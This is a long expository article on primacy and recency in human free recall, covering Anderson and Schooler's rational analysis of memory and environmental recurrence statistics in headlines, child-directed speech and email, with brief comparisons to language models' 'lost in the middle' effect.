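# Primacy and recency in human memory as adaptations to demand, and their use in explaining machine behaviour

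## Serial position effects and how they are measured

People who study a list of words and then try to recall it remember the first and last words best. Psychologists call this the serial position effect, which consists of a primacy effect for the first words and a recency effect for the last. In the standard demonstration, from 1962, the psychologist Bennet Murdock presented students with lists of 10 to 40 common words, at a rate of one word every one or two seconds. After each list, he asked them to recall as many words as they could, in any order.

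Each student was tested on only one of six combinations of list length and speed. Simply Psychology's *Serial Position Effect (Glanzer & Cunitz, 1966)* gives the number of students as 103, but the archived data cover 90, according to *Analyzing Murdock (1962) Free Recall Data*, a tutorial for the recall-analysis package Quail. Each condition has fifteen people with 80 lists apiece, so each curve is based on 1,200 lists. Kahana's *Associative retrieval processes in free recall* (1996) plots the curve for the 30-word lists and describes the typical shape as a small primacy effect, a large recency effect and a generally flat middle. The usual label, "U-shaped", overstates the primacy effect. In Murdock's data, recency covered the last eight positions and primacy only the first three or four, which leaves about 28 words of a 40-word list in the flat middle.

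How much better people recall the first and last words than the middle ones depends on the list. In *The Atkinson-Shiffrin model is ill-defined*, a critique of a well-known theory of short-term memory, Tarnow used Murdock's data to calculate how many words people recalled per list, and compared recall of the first word with recall of the worst-remembered word in the middle.

| Words in list | Seconds per word | Words recalled | Share of list | Recall of first word ÷ recall of worst middle word |
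|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 6.4 | 64% | 1.5 |
| 15 | 2 | 8.2 | 55% | 1.7 |
| 20 | 2 | 8.4 | 42% | 2.4 |
| 20 | 1 | 6.8 | 34% | 3.3 |
| 30 | 1 | 8.5 | 28% | 2.9 |
| 40 | 1 | 8.1 | 20% | 3.5 |

People who heard 40 words recalled about as many as people who heard 15. Past a certain length, extra words mostly lengthen the trough in the middle of the curve. In the two 20-word conditions, an extra second per word raised the total recalled by about a word and a half, and it improved recall in the trough proportionately more than recall of the first word.

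Since the late 1980s, when John Anderson and Robert Milson published the founding work, one line of theory has argued that the trough is not a defect. On this view, recency reflects the tendency of things that came up lately to come up again soon, and primacy follows from the best way to search a whole list. Language models often show a similar dip, known as "lost in the middle", in which they make poorer use of information in the middle of a long input. Some researchers now explain that dip with the same reasoning. Whether the comparison holds depends a good deal on the task and on what the experimenter counts.

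### Free recall, serial recall and running span

Murdock's task was free recall, in which people may report the list in any order. Lohnas (2022), in *Free recall and memory search*, compares it to asking someone what they did last weekend. The person knows which period to recall but gets no further hints and can answer in any order. Serial recall uses the same kind of list but requires the original order, and conventional scoring counts a word as correct only if the person recalls it in its original position.

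In their review of both literatures, *The Working Memory Model and the relationship between immediate serial recall*, Ward and Beaman (2024) report that serial recall typically shows strong primacy and little or no recency, while free recall shows weaker primacy and strong recency. This difference matters because most rational accounts of primacy, and most experiments on machines, concern free recall. An argument for why a searcher who can start anywhere should start at the beginning does little to explain serial recall, where the instructions dictate the starting point.

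Some of the gap between free and serial recall may come from experimenters' choices of list length and scoring rule. Ward and Beaman note that classic free recall studies used lists of 10 to 40 words, while classic serial recall studies used 5 to 8. The scoring rules also differ. Suppose someone hears six words, misses the second and recalls the other five in order. Free recall scoring credits all five, but serial scoring credits only the first, because every word after the gap is recalled one position too early. The recency effect then disappears from the serial scores, even though the person remembered the end of the list.

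Free recall and serial recall produce different curves even when the lists are the same length. In an experiment that Ward and Beaman describe, Bhatarah and colleagues gave people eight-word lists and told some of them only after the last word which kind of recall to attempt. Free recall produced a U-shaped curve, and serial recall produced long primacy with little or no recency, each under its own scoring rule. Knowing the task in advance barely changed either curve, so the difference seems to arise during recall or scoring rather than while people study the words.

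Running span tests recall of only the end of a list. In *The Time Course of Updating in Running Span*, people saw or heard four to twelve items without knowing when the list would stop, then tried to report the last four in order. Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Lost in the Middle*, adapted the task for language models. Their version has a cue after the list to report the last *n* items in any order, with *n* drawn at random from 1 to 7. If each value of *n* is equally likely, every trial requires the final item, six in seven require the one before it, one in seven requires the seventh from the end, and none requires anything earlier. The retrieval demand of a task or environment is how often it requires items from each distance into the past. In running span this demand falls steeply with distance, while in free recall it is flat because every trial requires every item.

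### What the measures count

Three measures do most of the work in this field. The serial position curve gives, for each position in the list, the share of trials on which the person recalled that item at some point:

SPC(*i*) = trials with item *i* among the words recalled ÷ all trials

Added up over all positions, the curve equals the average number of words recalled per list. It contains no information about order.

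The probability of first recall looks only at the opening word of each attempt:

PFR(*i*) = trials that open with item *i* ÷ all trials

When people recall a long list immediately, they tend to start with a recent item. Kahana reports that after hearing a list, people begin about three items from the end, continue forward to the last item and then turn to earlier parts of the list. After reading one, they tend to begin with the last word and work backwards.

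The conditional response probability describes the steps from one recalled word to the next. Each step has a lag, the number of list positions it covers, positive for forward and negative for backward:

CRP(*t*) = steps made with lag *t* ÷ steps that could have had lag *t*

The denominator is easy to get wrong, so it helps to work through a small example by hand. A person studies a list of five words, w1 to w5, then recalls w3, w1 and w4, in that order, and stops.

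| Step | Lag made | Lags possible at that moment |
|---|---|---|
| w3 to w1 | −2 | −2, −1, +1, +2 |
| w1 to w4 | +3 | +1, +3, +4 |

A lag of +2 from w1 would lead back to w3, which the person has already recalled, so it does not count as possible. The person took the only chance at −2 and the only chance at +3, so both probabilities are 1. There were two chances at +1, w3 to w4 and w1 to w2, and the person took neither, so CRP(+1) = 0/2 = 0. (Salvatore and colleagues, whose example this is, count only the missed step from w3 to w4 and write 0/1. Their own definition gives two chances, but the probability is zero either way.) Real analyses pool the counts over many lists before dividing.

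Dividing by opportunities matters because someone who starts near the end of a long list has nearly all the remaining words behind them, so a raw count of forward and backward steps partly reflects where they started. In 1962 Asch and Ebenholz counted steps and found that only 18% went to the next word in the list, with no significant difference between forward and backward steps overall. They concluded that the order of recall had little to do with the order of study. Kahana introduced the conditional measure in 1996, applied it to six data sets, four of them Murdock's, and concluded the opposite. Steps between neighbouring words were about three times as likely as steps between distant ones, and steps to the next word were about twice as likely as steps to the previous one. He excluded the first three words of each recall, where the recency effect is strongest.

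### Two senses of primacy

"Primacy" can mean that people recall the first items on a list more accurately, which the serial position curve measures, or that they start recall with those items, which the probability of first recall measures. The value of one measure does not determine the value of the other.

In people they usually go together. Ward, Tan and Grenfell-Essam (2010), in *Examining the relationship between free recall and immediate serial recall*, gave 55 people lists of 1 to 15 words for free recall, without telling them how long each list would be. On short lists people mostly opened with the first word. The habit faded fastest between four and six words, where each extra word cut the share of such openings by about 17 percentage points, and on longer lists people increasingly opened with one of the last four words. The researchers then sorted the trials by opening word. For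 six-word lists the proportions recalled were as follows:

| Opening word and scoring rule | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First word, any order counts | 1.00 | .67 | .59 | .59 | .46 | .53 |
| First word, only the original position counts | 1.00 | .63 | .42 | .33 | .17 | .13 |
| One of the last four, any order counts | .48 | .32 | .44 | .54 | .79 | .88 |

The sorting guarantees the 1.00s. The top and bottom rows look like results from different experiments, although the task, words and list length were the same. The top two rows come from identical trials, so the change in scoring rule alone lowers the last word's score from .53 to .13. The table does not prove that the starting point causes the curve, because people chose where to start. A trial on which the early words happened to be well memorized might produce both an early start and good recall of those words.

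Where people start their recall also does not fully determine which items they remember best. In *Common Modality Effects in Immediate Free Recall and Immediate Serial Recall*, people who began with the first word showed extended recency if they had heard the list, but little or none if they had read it silently. *Serial memory for landmarks encountered during route navigation* reports a clearer difference between where people started and what they remembered best. When asked to recall landmarks from a route in any order, people tended to begin with the early ones, but in one of the learning conditions they remembered the late ones better.

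Primacy can mean better recall of early items or a tendency to recall them first, and machines can show the second without the first. When Salvatore and colleagues trained language models on free recall of 64-word lists, the models reproduced nearly every word from every position, so their serial position curve was flat and near ceiling. They still had a strong tendency to start at the beginning of the list, which the researchers call primacy. This is a fair use of the word, but it describes the order of recall rather than its accuracy.

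Recency also has a broader meaning. *Laws of Human Memory* (Kahana, Diamond and Aka, 2022) treats it as a general regularity that holds over minutes, months and years as well as over the last few words of a list. For example, people who have parked in a place only once remember the spot about as well after a month as after two hours, while people who park there repeatedly remember the latest spots best. The rational account of recency is mainly about this broader meaning, and it needs a further step to explain better memory for the last eight words of a laboratory list.

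### Rational analysis

Rational analysis explains a behaviour as the best solution to a problem in the environment. Anderson set out the procedure in 1990, and Zhang, Griffiths and Norman (2022) follow it in five steps in *Optimal policies for free recall*. The analyst states the system's goal, describes the environment to which it has adapted, assumes as little as possible about its computational limits, derives the optimal behaviour under these assumptions, and compares the result with what people do. For free recall, the goal might be to report as many words as possible. The analysis does not assume that people work out the optimum consciously. It addresses why people have the familiar recall patterns, whereas a model of mechanism addresses how memory produces them. Zhang and colleagues point out that their memory model can produce these patterns or not, depending on how researchers set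 its parameters, so the model alone does not explain why people have them. An analyst who can freely choose the goal and environment can make almost any behaviour come out optimal. Researchers can guard against this by measuring the environment independently and making predictions that could fail when compared with people's behaviour.

### Language models in brief

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes how likely each possible token is to come next. During training, it does this at each point in a passage, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, so that the token that actually came next would have received a higher probability. Developers repeat this over enormous amounts of text. Chatbots then go through further training that builds on next-token prediction.

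Most current models are transformers, networks built around an operation called attention. For each token, an attention unit scores the tokens available to it, converts the scores into weights that add up to one, and combines information from those positions in proportion to the weights. Causal masking restricts each token to information from itself and earlier tokens. Without the mask, training would be pointless because the model could see the next token, which it is supposed to predict. The mask also makes positions unequal. In an input of *n* tokens, the token at position *k* is available to *n* − *k* + 1 positions, so the first token is available to all *n* positions and the last only to its own. People studying a list face a similar restriction because they cannot rehearse a word before it appears.

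The context window is the largest number of tokens that a model can process at once. The model can use input only while it is in the window, whereas what it learned in training stays in its weights from one conversation to the next. A model can name the capital of Peru from its weights, but to answer a question about clause 14 of a long contract it has just received, it has to find the answer in its input. The list experiments on models and the lost-in-the-middle tests concern material in the input. In a standard transformer, that material does not fade. An early token is still intact ten thousand tokens later, so if the model fails to use it, the problem is retrieval. Training sets the weights, and the weights determine how the model retrieves. So if a model's neglect of the middle is an adaptation, it is an adaptation to the training data, and the retrieval demand to measure is the one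 in that text.

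## The theory that memory ranks items by how likely they are to be needed

Anderson and Milson's founding paper, *Human Memory: An Adaptive Perspective* (1989), starts from a problem that people share with libraries and computers. A person has an enormous number of memories but needs very few of them at any moment, and checking each one takes time or effort. A good memory system would therefore make the memories most likely to be needed the easiest to retrieve. Anderson and Milson call the chance that a particular memory is needed now its need probability. Anderson extended the approach to other kinds of thinking in *The Adaptive Character of Thought* (1990).

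The theory depends on memory having limits. *An Integrated Computational Framework for the Neurobiology of Memory* (Stocco, Rice and colleagues, 2023) compares people with Funes, the Borges character who remembers everything. A creature without limits could keep every memory equally available, so it would have no reason to rank them.

### When to stop searching

The rule for searching memory appears in compact form in Anderson and Schooler's *Reflections of the Environment in Memory* (1991). The system considers memories in order of need probability *p*, highest first. Considering a memory costs *C*, and a successful retrieval brings a gain *G*. Search should stop when *C* exceeds *pG*. With a cost of 1 and a gain of 20, the sums might look like this:

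| Memory | *p* | Expected gain, *pG* | Expected gain minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | .40 | 8.0 | +7.0 |
| Second | .20 | 4.0 | +3.0 |
| Third | .08 | 1.6 | +0.6 |
| Fourth | .04 | 0.8 | −0.2 |
| Fifth | .01 | 0.2 | −0.8 |

The search ends after the third memory. On the 4% of occasions when the person needs the fourth, they will fail to recall it, even though the memory is intact. On this theory, some forgetting results from using a sensible cut-off, which here is a need probability of .05, or odds of 1 to 19. If the gain rose to 30, the fourth memory would be worth checking, so people should search longer when more is at stake.

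The example assumes that needing one memory doesn't affect the probability of needing another. If the person needed exactly one, ruling out the first three would raise the fourth's probability from .04 to .125, and the search should continue. The theory also allows people to consider many memories at once instead of checking them one at a time. Anderson and Schooler preferred this version, in which more resources go to the memories more likely to be needed.

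The probability that a memory will be needed depends on how often and how recently the person has used it, and on the current context. *Recency and Context* (Schooler and Anderson, 1993) estimates this probability by multiplying a history factor, which includes recency, by a context factor. In its sample of *New York Times* headlines, the word "AIDS" appeared in 1.8% of all headlines but in 75% of those that contained "virus", so "AIDS" was about 41 times as likely to appear in a headline with "virus" as in headlines overall.

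### Estimating need from past use

Anderson and Milson had no records of how often people need their memories, so they adapted a model of library loans. The statistician Quentin Burrell had published it in *A Simple Stochastic Model for Library Loans* (1980), partly to help librarians judge the effects of moving little-used books out of the main collection. The model assumes that books differ in popularity and that each book is borrowed at random moments, at a constant average rate that depends on its popularity. Worthington and Hindle pointed out in *Simple Stochastic Models for Library Loans* (1980) that Burrell's model was one of several possible explanations for the loan counts.

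Demand for library books is very uneven. Burrell (1990) reports in *Empirical Prediction of Library Circulations Based on Negative Binomial Processes* that at the University of Saskatchewan, 63,251 of 68,590 items had no loans in 1977–78 and five had six or more. One of his forecasts, based on loans nine years earlier and an estimate of how fast books lose readers, was that 63,496 items would have no loans that year. That forecast came from a model related to the 1980 one, which Burrell considered a reasonable and simpler approximation.

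A librarian can't observe a book's true rate of loans, λ, and has to infer it from the book's record. Suppose that the rates across the whole collection follow a gamma distribution, a flexible family of skewed curves whose height at λ is proportional to

λ^(*v* − 1) × e^(−*b*λ)

Burrell's original model is the case *v* = 1. For a book with rate λ, the chance of *n* loans in *t* days is proportional to λ^*n* × e^(−λ*t*). Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, multiplies the two:

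λ^(*v* + *n* − 1) × e^(−(*b* + *t*)λ)

This is another gamma curve, with *v* + *n* in place of *v* and *b* + *t* in place of *b*. The mean of a gamma distribution is the first number divided by the second, so

estimated rate = (*v* + *n*) ÷ (*b* + *t*)

In effect, the librarian adds an imaginary record of *v* loans in *b* days to the real one. The same formula works for memories, with uses in place of loans. When the rate of use is low, the expected number of uses in a day is close to the chance of at least one use, which is the need probability for that day.

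With *v* = 1 and *b* = 20, the estimate for an item with one recorded use falls as follows:

| Days on record | Estimated uses per day |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 ÷ 21 = .095 |
| 10 | 2 ÷ 30 = .067 |
| 100 | 2 ÷ 120 = .017 |
| 1,000 | 2 ÷ 1,020 = .002 |

Each day without a use is further evidence that the rate is low. The estimate falls fourfold between 10 and 100 days and about eightfold between 100 and 1,000. A power function, in which the estimate is proportional to *t* raised to a fixed power, would fall by the same factor over both intervals, so this simple version only approaches a power function at long delays. At any given age, each extra use adds the same amount to the estimate.

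Engineers face much the same problem when they decide what a computer should keep in its fast memory, or cache. *BRAG* (2026), which applies similar reasoning to document retrieval, notes that caches usually rank items by simple scores such as recency and frequency.

### Why timing matters only if rates change

The estimate in the table falls because of the item's age, not the time since its last use. The fall looks like a recency effect because the two are equal when an item's only use is at the start of its record. Suppose a library bought two books 100 days ago and has lent each of them four times. One had all its loans in the first 50 days, and the other had some in the last week. The formula gives both the same estimate, (1 + 4) ÷ (20 + 100), or .042 loans a day.

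This follows from the constant rate. The probability of a particular series of gaps between loans is

λe^(−λ*g*₁) × λe^(−λ*g*₂) × … × e^(−λ*g*_last) = λ^*n* × e^(−λ*t*)

The gaps always add up to *t*, however the loans fall, so the timing drops out and only the count and the age remain.

Ageing alone does not make the timing of past loans informative. *A Note on Ageing in a Library Circulation Model* (Burrell, 1985) assumes that books lose popularity exponentially. But if every book fades at the same known rate, two books of the same age have lost the same share of their popularity, so the dates of their loans still don't help predict which is more likely to be borrowed next. Timing becomes informative when some items fade faster than others, or when popularity rises and falls unpredictably.

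Suppose half the books are steady, with .04 loans a day throughout the 100 days, and half are fads, with .08 loans a day for 50 days and none afterwards. Both kinds average four loans in 100 days. A book with four loans, at least one of them in the second half, must be steady, so its estimate for tomorrow is .04. Four loans in the first half and none since are 2⁴, or 16, times as likely for a fad as for a steady book. A book with that record has a 1 in 17 chance of being steady, so its estimate is .04 ÷ 17, or .0024. The two books have the same age and the same number of loans, but the one borrowed more recently ranks far higher.

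Anderson and Milson similarly assumed that memories' rates of use fluctuate, and that some memories are more volatile than others. Schooler and Anderson (1991), in *Does Memory Reflect Statistical Regularity in the Environment?*, admitted that the assumption of changing rates was the weaker half of the model. The published data on libraries and computer files supported different rates for different items, but Anderson and Milson had no hard evidence that the rates changed, and the raw records that could have settled the question were unavailable. So in 1989 the theory's account of recency in the strict sense, a preference for the more recently used of two items with the same age and number of uses, rested on an assumption that nobody had checked.

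### From need to recall

Experimenters can't observe need probabilities in someone's head. They observe whether people recall an item and how long it takes, so the theory has to connect these to need. A sharp cut-off would make recall all or nothing, with every item above it recalled and every item below it lost. Real recall is more gradual, and the theory attributes this to noise in the system's estimates. With suitable noise, Schooler and Anderson's 1993 equation becomes

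recall odds = (need odds ÷ cut-off odds)^(1/*s*)

where *s* reflects the amount of noise. Take *s* = 2. An item exactly at the cut-off has recall odds of 1, a 50% chance. An item with four times the cut-off's need odds has recall odds of 2, or 67%, and one with a hundred times has recall odds of 10, or 91%.

This equation is why so much of the argument concerns power functions. If need odds fall with time as *t*^(−0.8), then with *s* = 2 recall odds fall as *t*^(−0.4), which is still a power function. An exponential decline in need would produce an exponential decline in recall odds. Researchers can therefore compare the shape of forgetting with the shape of the environment without knowing the costs, the gains or the noise. However, a mismatch between the two exponents can't count against the theory, because *s* can be adjusted to account for it.

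If the system searches memories from highest need odds to lowest, the time to recall one is proportional to the number ahead of it. Most memories have need odds near zero and a few have high odds. Anderson and Schooler describe this with a distribution from Herbert Simon and Yuji Ijiri's work on the sizes of firms, in which the density of items with odds *x* is proportional to *x*^(−*k*). The number of memories with odds above *q* is then proportional to *q*^(−(*k* − 1)). When *k* is 2, a value that Simon and Ijiri often found, halving a memory's need odds doubles the number ahead of it and therefore its recall time. If need odds fall as *t*^(−0.8), recall time rises as *t*^(0.8).

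Forgetting has roughly this shape. In the 1880s Hermann Ebbinghaus memorized lists of nonsense syllables and measured how much effort he saved when relearning them 20 minutes to 31 days later. Anderson and Schooler fitted his savings with 47.56 × *T*^(−0.126), where *T* is the delay in hours. Each tenfold increase in delay cuts the savings by about a quarter, whereas exponential forgetting would remove a fixed share every hour and fits his data badly. Goldwater (2010) notes in *Cognitive Modeling Lecture 9* that averaging over people can produce a power function even when their individual curves have another shape, but that there is also evidence for power functions in individuals. Anderson and Schooler did not insist that the functions were exact, and their argument requires only that the same function be a good approximation in both memory and the world.

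### The strength equation and ACT-R

In the same 1991 paper, Anderson and Schooler proposed a formula for the strength of a memory, which stands for its need odds. Each encounter with an item leaves a trace, every trace weakens as a power of its age, and the traces add up. Leaving out a scale factor, the strength after *n* encounters is

*S* = *t*₁^(−*d*₁) + *t*₂^(−*d*₂) + … + *t*ₙ^(−*d*ₙ)

where *t*₁ is the time since the first encounter, *t*₂ the time since the second, and so on. The exponent *d*₁ depends on the material. For each later trace, the exponent is 0.61 × (time since the previous encounter)^(−*d*₁), or *d*₁ if that is larger. A trace that follows closely on another therefore fades faster.

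The purpose of that last rule is to reproduce the spacing effect. In 1976 Arthur Glenberg had people study items twice and varied both the gap between the two presentations and the delay before the test. Short gaps were better for an early test and long gaps for a late one. With *d*₁ = 0.125, the value that Anderson and Schooler used for his experiment, the formula gives the same reversal:

| Gap between presentations | Strength 2 units after the second | Strength 64 units after the second |
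|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 1.53 | 0.67 |
| 40 units | 1.39 | 0.76 |

Fads are one possible reason for it. Two uses close together, followed by a long period without use, suggest a brief burst of demand, while two uses far apart suggest lasting relevance. But the formula does not follow from the loan model. Anderson and Schooler chose it because it fitted the data, and called its exact form "a bit arbitrary".

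A simpler version became the core of memory in ACT-R, a widely used computer framework for simulating human thought that Anderson developed. As Stocco and colleagues explain, ACT-R gives each memory a base-level activation, which approximates the logarithm of its need odds before any effect of context:

*B* = ln(*t*₁^(−*d*) + *t*₂^(−*d*) + … + *t*ₙ^(−*d*))

Here every trace has the same exponent, which modellers usually set at 0.5. The equation can be applied, for example, to a list of 20 words presented at two seconds each, with a test immediately afterwards. In this example, the person silently repeats the first word three times while the next few words go by.

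| Word | Seconds since each presentation or repetition | Sum of traces | *B* |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, without repetition | 40 | 0.16 | −1.84 |
| First, with three repetitions | 40, 38, 36, 34 | 0.66 | −0.42 |
| Middle | 20 | 0.22 | −1.50 |
| Last | 2 | 0.71 | −0.35 |

On its own, the equation predicts recency but not primacy. Without repetition, the first word is the oldest and has the lowest activation on the list, and Goldwater's lecture lists primacy as an effect the rational model fails to predict. Anderson and Milson treated rehearsal as a strategy by which people change the statistics that memory receives, and in the table three repetitions raise the first word's activation almost to that of the last. The equation can therefore account for primacy if people rehearse early words more.

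Even the recency in the table needs some defence, because every word is equally needed in free recall. The theory can explain it only if memory applies the odds of ordinary life to a laboratory task in which they don't hold. A pattern found over days must also be extended to seconds. Anderson and Schooler justify this on the grounds that power functions seem to describe forgetting from a few seconds to years, with no visible break between short-term and long-term memory.

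The simpler ACT-R equation also fails to produce the spacing effect. With a single exponent, a longer gap only makes the first trace older and weaker. Philip Pavlik and Anderson later fixed this by making each new trace fade faster if the memory is already active when the trace forms. In *The environmental basis of memory* (2023), none of the existing memory models tested did well at predicting when words would recur in tweets and Reddit comments. A new model based on Anderson and Milson's loan model did better, both on this task and on a wide range of memory experiments.

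### Objections and replies

Herbert Simon, whose distribution of firm sizes had supplied part of the theory, objected, according to Anderson and Schooler, that its predictions depended on auxiliary assumptions about the environment and not on the idea that memory is optimal. The example of the two library books supports his objection, because an optimal librarian shows no recency effect between books of the same age and loan count unless the model of the collection includes fads. The choice of distribution matters too. Burrell's *Alternative Models for Library Circulation Data* (1982) showed that several distributions of popularity could fit a year of loans but have quite different long-term implications.

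Anderson and Schooler replied by setting the model aside and counting how often words and correspondents recurred in newspaper headlines, speech to children and Anderson's own email. If the counts themselves have the shape of forgetting curves, the theory can explain that shape without assuming anything about fads. This answers Simon's objection about the environment, but other assumptions remain. For example, the theory treats a word in a headline as a demand on the reader's memory, and it assumes a particular kind of noise in turning need odds into recall odds.

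Later critics questioned rational models of thinking in general. Matt Jones and Bradley Love, in *Bayesian Fundamentalism or Enlightenment?* (2011), argued that such models had too few constraints, because modellers ignored much of the evidence about mental processes and seldom measured the environments they assumed. Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, in *How Robust Are Probabilistic Models of Higher-Level Cognition?* (2013), argued that findings of optimal thinking often depended on which tasks researchers reported and on assumptions chosen separately for each task. The criticism about measurement applies less to the memory theory than to most rational models, because Anderson and Schooler collected data on real environments. The criticism about assumptions is harder to answer, because the theory's costs, gains and noise can all be adjusted.

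In *The Rational Analysis of Mind and Behavior*, Chater and Oaksford defend rational analysis as an empirical programme, which implies that its predictions can fail. One prediction that failed was that a helpful context multiplies the odds of recall by the same factor however long ago the person met the word, which should hold if history and context contribute independently to need. Schooler and Anderson found that headlines and speech to children roughly fitted this pattern, but human recall did not. They had people read and classify headlines, and later complete a word from its first two letters after seeing a related or unrelated word. Across three experiments, people forgot more slowly when the cue was strongly related, with an exponent of 0.12 against 0.22 for weak cues. That difference was only marginally significant, but a fourth experiment with other materials found a clearer one,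 0.45 against 0.65.

Schooler and Anderson reported this failure, but they also reported that need odds from the headlines accounted for 94% of the variation in recall odds across the first three experiments. That figure is weaker support than it sounds, because a theory can fit the data well overall and still wrongly predict how two factors combine. Some newer work aims to make predictions in advance, which are harder to explain away if they fail. *A More Rational Theory of Memory?* describes an algorithm that uses Twitter and Reddit data to predict, before an experiment takes place, how fast people will recognize items.

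Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths's *Resource-Rational Analysis* (2020) addresses the neglect of mental processes. The analyst specifies which operations the mind can carry out and how much effort each one takes, then looks for the procedure that best balances reward against effort. The stopping rule is a small early example, since Anderson's *Is human cognition adaptive?* (1991) described retrieval as a trade-off between the chance of finding the relevant memories and the effort of looking. Including mental limits makes the models more realistic but gives the analyst more to choose, so the limits need to be measured separately. Anderson and two colleagues did this for a fast video game by measuring how precisely each player moved and using that to predict how they would play.

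For memory, the 1993 fit does not test the stopping rule. Changing the ratio of costs to benefits only moves the line relating need odds to recall odds up or down, and the fitting procedure sets the line's height anyway, so a good fit doesn't show whether people give up at the right moment. To test that, an experimenter has to change how demanding a search is or how much success is worth, and see whether people stop earlier or later as a result.

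## How often things recur in news, speech, mail and text

Anderson and Schooler could not follow people around and record every time they needed a piece of information, so they used records in which each entry plausibly makes a demand on someone's memory. The first was 730 days of *New York Times* headlines, from January 1986 to December 1987. When "Qaddafi" appears in a headline, a reader has to remember who Qaddafi is to decide whether to read the article. The second was transcripts of speech to children, in which the child has to recall the meaning of each word. The third was the email that Anderson received between March 1985 and December 1989, in which each message required him to recall what he knew about the sender.

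For the headlines and the email, they took a window of 100 days and tested how well its contents predicted day 101. For the speech, they used 100 utterances to predict the 101st. "Reagan", for example, appeared on 52 days of one window. A single item either appears next or doesn't, so they pooled all the items with the same record of appearances and treated the share that appeared next as the need probability for that record.

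### Frequency, recency and spacing in the three records

The chance that an item would appear rose linearly with the number of times it had appeared before. A word that had been in the headlines on 20 of the last 100 days had about a 20% chance of being there the next day. In speech to children, the chance was 0.76 times the past proportion, and in email it was 0.9 times. Anderson and Schooler attribute the shortfall to new items, which would make up about a quarter of the words in the speech. The result for headlines can only be approximate, because an exact match with the past proportion would mean that no new words ever appeared.

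Under the theory, need odds should be a power function of frequency, and a power function fitted well for items that appeared fewer than 50 times. The exceptions, which appeared more often, were a few function words in the headlines and two of Anderson's correspondents. Anderson and Schooler did not consider them a problem, because no memory experiment repeats an item on nearly every day of a person's life.

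For recency, they plotted the odds of an appearance against the time since the last one. All three records gave power functions, with exponents of 0.73 for headlines, 0.77 for speech and 0.83 for email, and none fitted an exponential. The equation for the headlines, in natural logarithms, is

ln(need odds) = −1.95 − 0.73 × ln(days since last appearance)

One day after an appearance, the last term is zero, so the odds are e^(−1.95), or 0.142. The probability is therefore 0.142 ÷ 1.142, or 12.5%. Each tenfold increase in the wait divides the odds by 10^0.73, or 5.4. The same calculation for email uses an intercept of −1.09.

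| Time since last appearance | Word in a headline | Message from a correspondent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 12.5% | 25% |
| 10 days | 2.6% | 4.7% |
| 100 days | 0.5% | 0.7% |

At long delays, a power function declines much more slowly than an exponential. For a word unseen for 100 days, the fitted power function gives a one in 200 chance of appearing the next day, whereas an exponential matched to the first two headline figures would give about one in 750 million.

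Anderson and Schooler looked for the spacing effect by taking items that had appeared exactly twice in the window and sorting them by the gap between the two appearances and the time since the second. Shortly after the second appearance, items with a short gap were more likely to return than items with a long gap, but after a long absence the reverse was true. This crossover occurred in all three records and resembles the one in Glenberg's experiment. The gap mattered much less than the time since the last appearance.

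Frequency and recency also combined in much the same way in headlines and speech as in memory. Anderson and Schooler split the items into those that had appeared 1–6 times and those that had appeared 7–12 times. In both headlines and speech, the two groups' recency curves were roughly parallel on a logarithmic scale. They found a similar pattern in old experiments, including one from 1962 that tested memory for groups of three consonants after 3 to 27 seconds and one from 1929 that tested memory for lists of nouns after 1 to 28 days.

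### Comparison with Ebbinghaus's forgetting curve

Ebbinghaus's savings fell with an exponent of 0.126, far more slowly than any of the environmental curves. On his fitted curve, savings fall from 32% after one day to 21% after 31 days, a loss of about a third. Over the same interval, the odds that a word returns to the headlines fall by 92%.

The theory doesn't require the exponents to agree, because noise in memory's estimates divides the exponent by *s* but leaves the form of the curve unchanged. An *s* of 5.8 would turn 0.73 into 0.126, though this calculation treats savings as if they were recall odds. Since *s* is free to vary, the comparison tests only whether both curves are power functions, and many processes produce a roughly straight line on logarithmic scales. A match in the exponents would have been much less likely to occur by chance.

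The delays in these records also overlap only partly with those in memory experiments. The headline curve runs from one day to 100 days, so it starts well after Ebbinghaus's earliest tests. The speech data cover shorter intervals, but these are counted in utterances instead of minutes. For longer delays, Schooler and Anderson cite a 1989 experiment in which Larry Squire gave people the names of television shows and asked whether each had really been broadcast. Performance fell roughly as a power function over the 15 years after a show's cancellation.

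### Power curves produced by averaging

Common words tend to have appeared recently, so a plot of recurrence against recency also reflects frequency. Suppose a newspaper uses only 111 words. One has a 50% chance of appearing on any day, ten have a 5% chance and a hundred have a 0.5% chance. These chances never change, so the time since a word's last appearance has no effect on its chance of appearing tomorrow. Pooling the words nevertheless produces a recency curve very like the real one:

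| Time since last appearance | Pooled chance in the imaginary paper | Fit to the *New York Times* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 18.5% | 12.5% |
| 10 days | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| 100 days | 0.5% | 0.5% |

On average, the words last seen yesterday come equally from the three groups, so their chance of appearing today is the average of 50%, 5% and 0.5%. The most common word is almost never among those unseen for ten days, and nearly all the words unseen for 100 days are rare. The curve falls because rare words make up more of the mixture as the time since a word was last seen grows.

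Anderson and Schooler recognized the problem. The remedy is to compare items with the same number of appearances, and their spacing analysis does this, since every item in it had appeared exactly twice. In the imaginary paper, such words would show no effect of recency at all. In the real records an effect remained. It was weaker than before in every case except email from people whose two messages came close together:

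| Record | Exponent, all items | Two appearances close together | Two appearances far apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headlines | 0.73 | 0.49 | 0.20 |
| Speech to children | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| Email | 0.83 | 1.03 | 0.48 |

When the time since a headline word last appeared grows tenfold, the odds that it will reappear fall by a factor of 5.4 for all words together, but by 1.6 for words whose appearances are widely spaced. A good part of the headline curve therefore comes from averaging across words. The rest is evidence that rates of use change, which Anderson and Milson assumed in 1989 but could not check.

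These controlled exponents are also fairer to compare with laboratory forgetting because, as Schooler and Anderson note, a typical retention experiment gives people the same exposure to every item and varies only the delay. The uncontrolled headline curve compares words with very different exposure, such as "the" and "Qaddafi".

Averaging can mislead researchers about memory systems too. In *Caching Algorithms and Rational Models of Memory*, Press, Pacer and colleagues (2014) ran the same headlines through simulated caches that each held a limited number of words. One cache always discarded the word that had appeared least often, regardless of when it had appeared. Its contents still showed a power-function recency curve, because frequent words are usually recent ones. A memory can therefore produce this curve without using recency. Experiments on forgetting avoid this problem by equalizing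 exposure. Ebbinghaus also avoided averaging over people by testing only himself, though he still averaged over lists, some of which may have been easier to retain than others.

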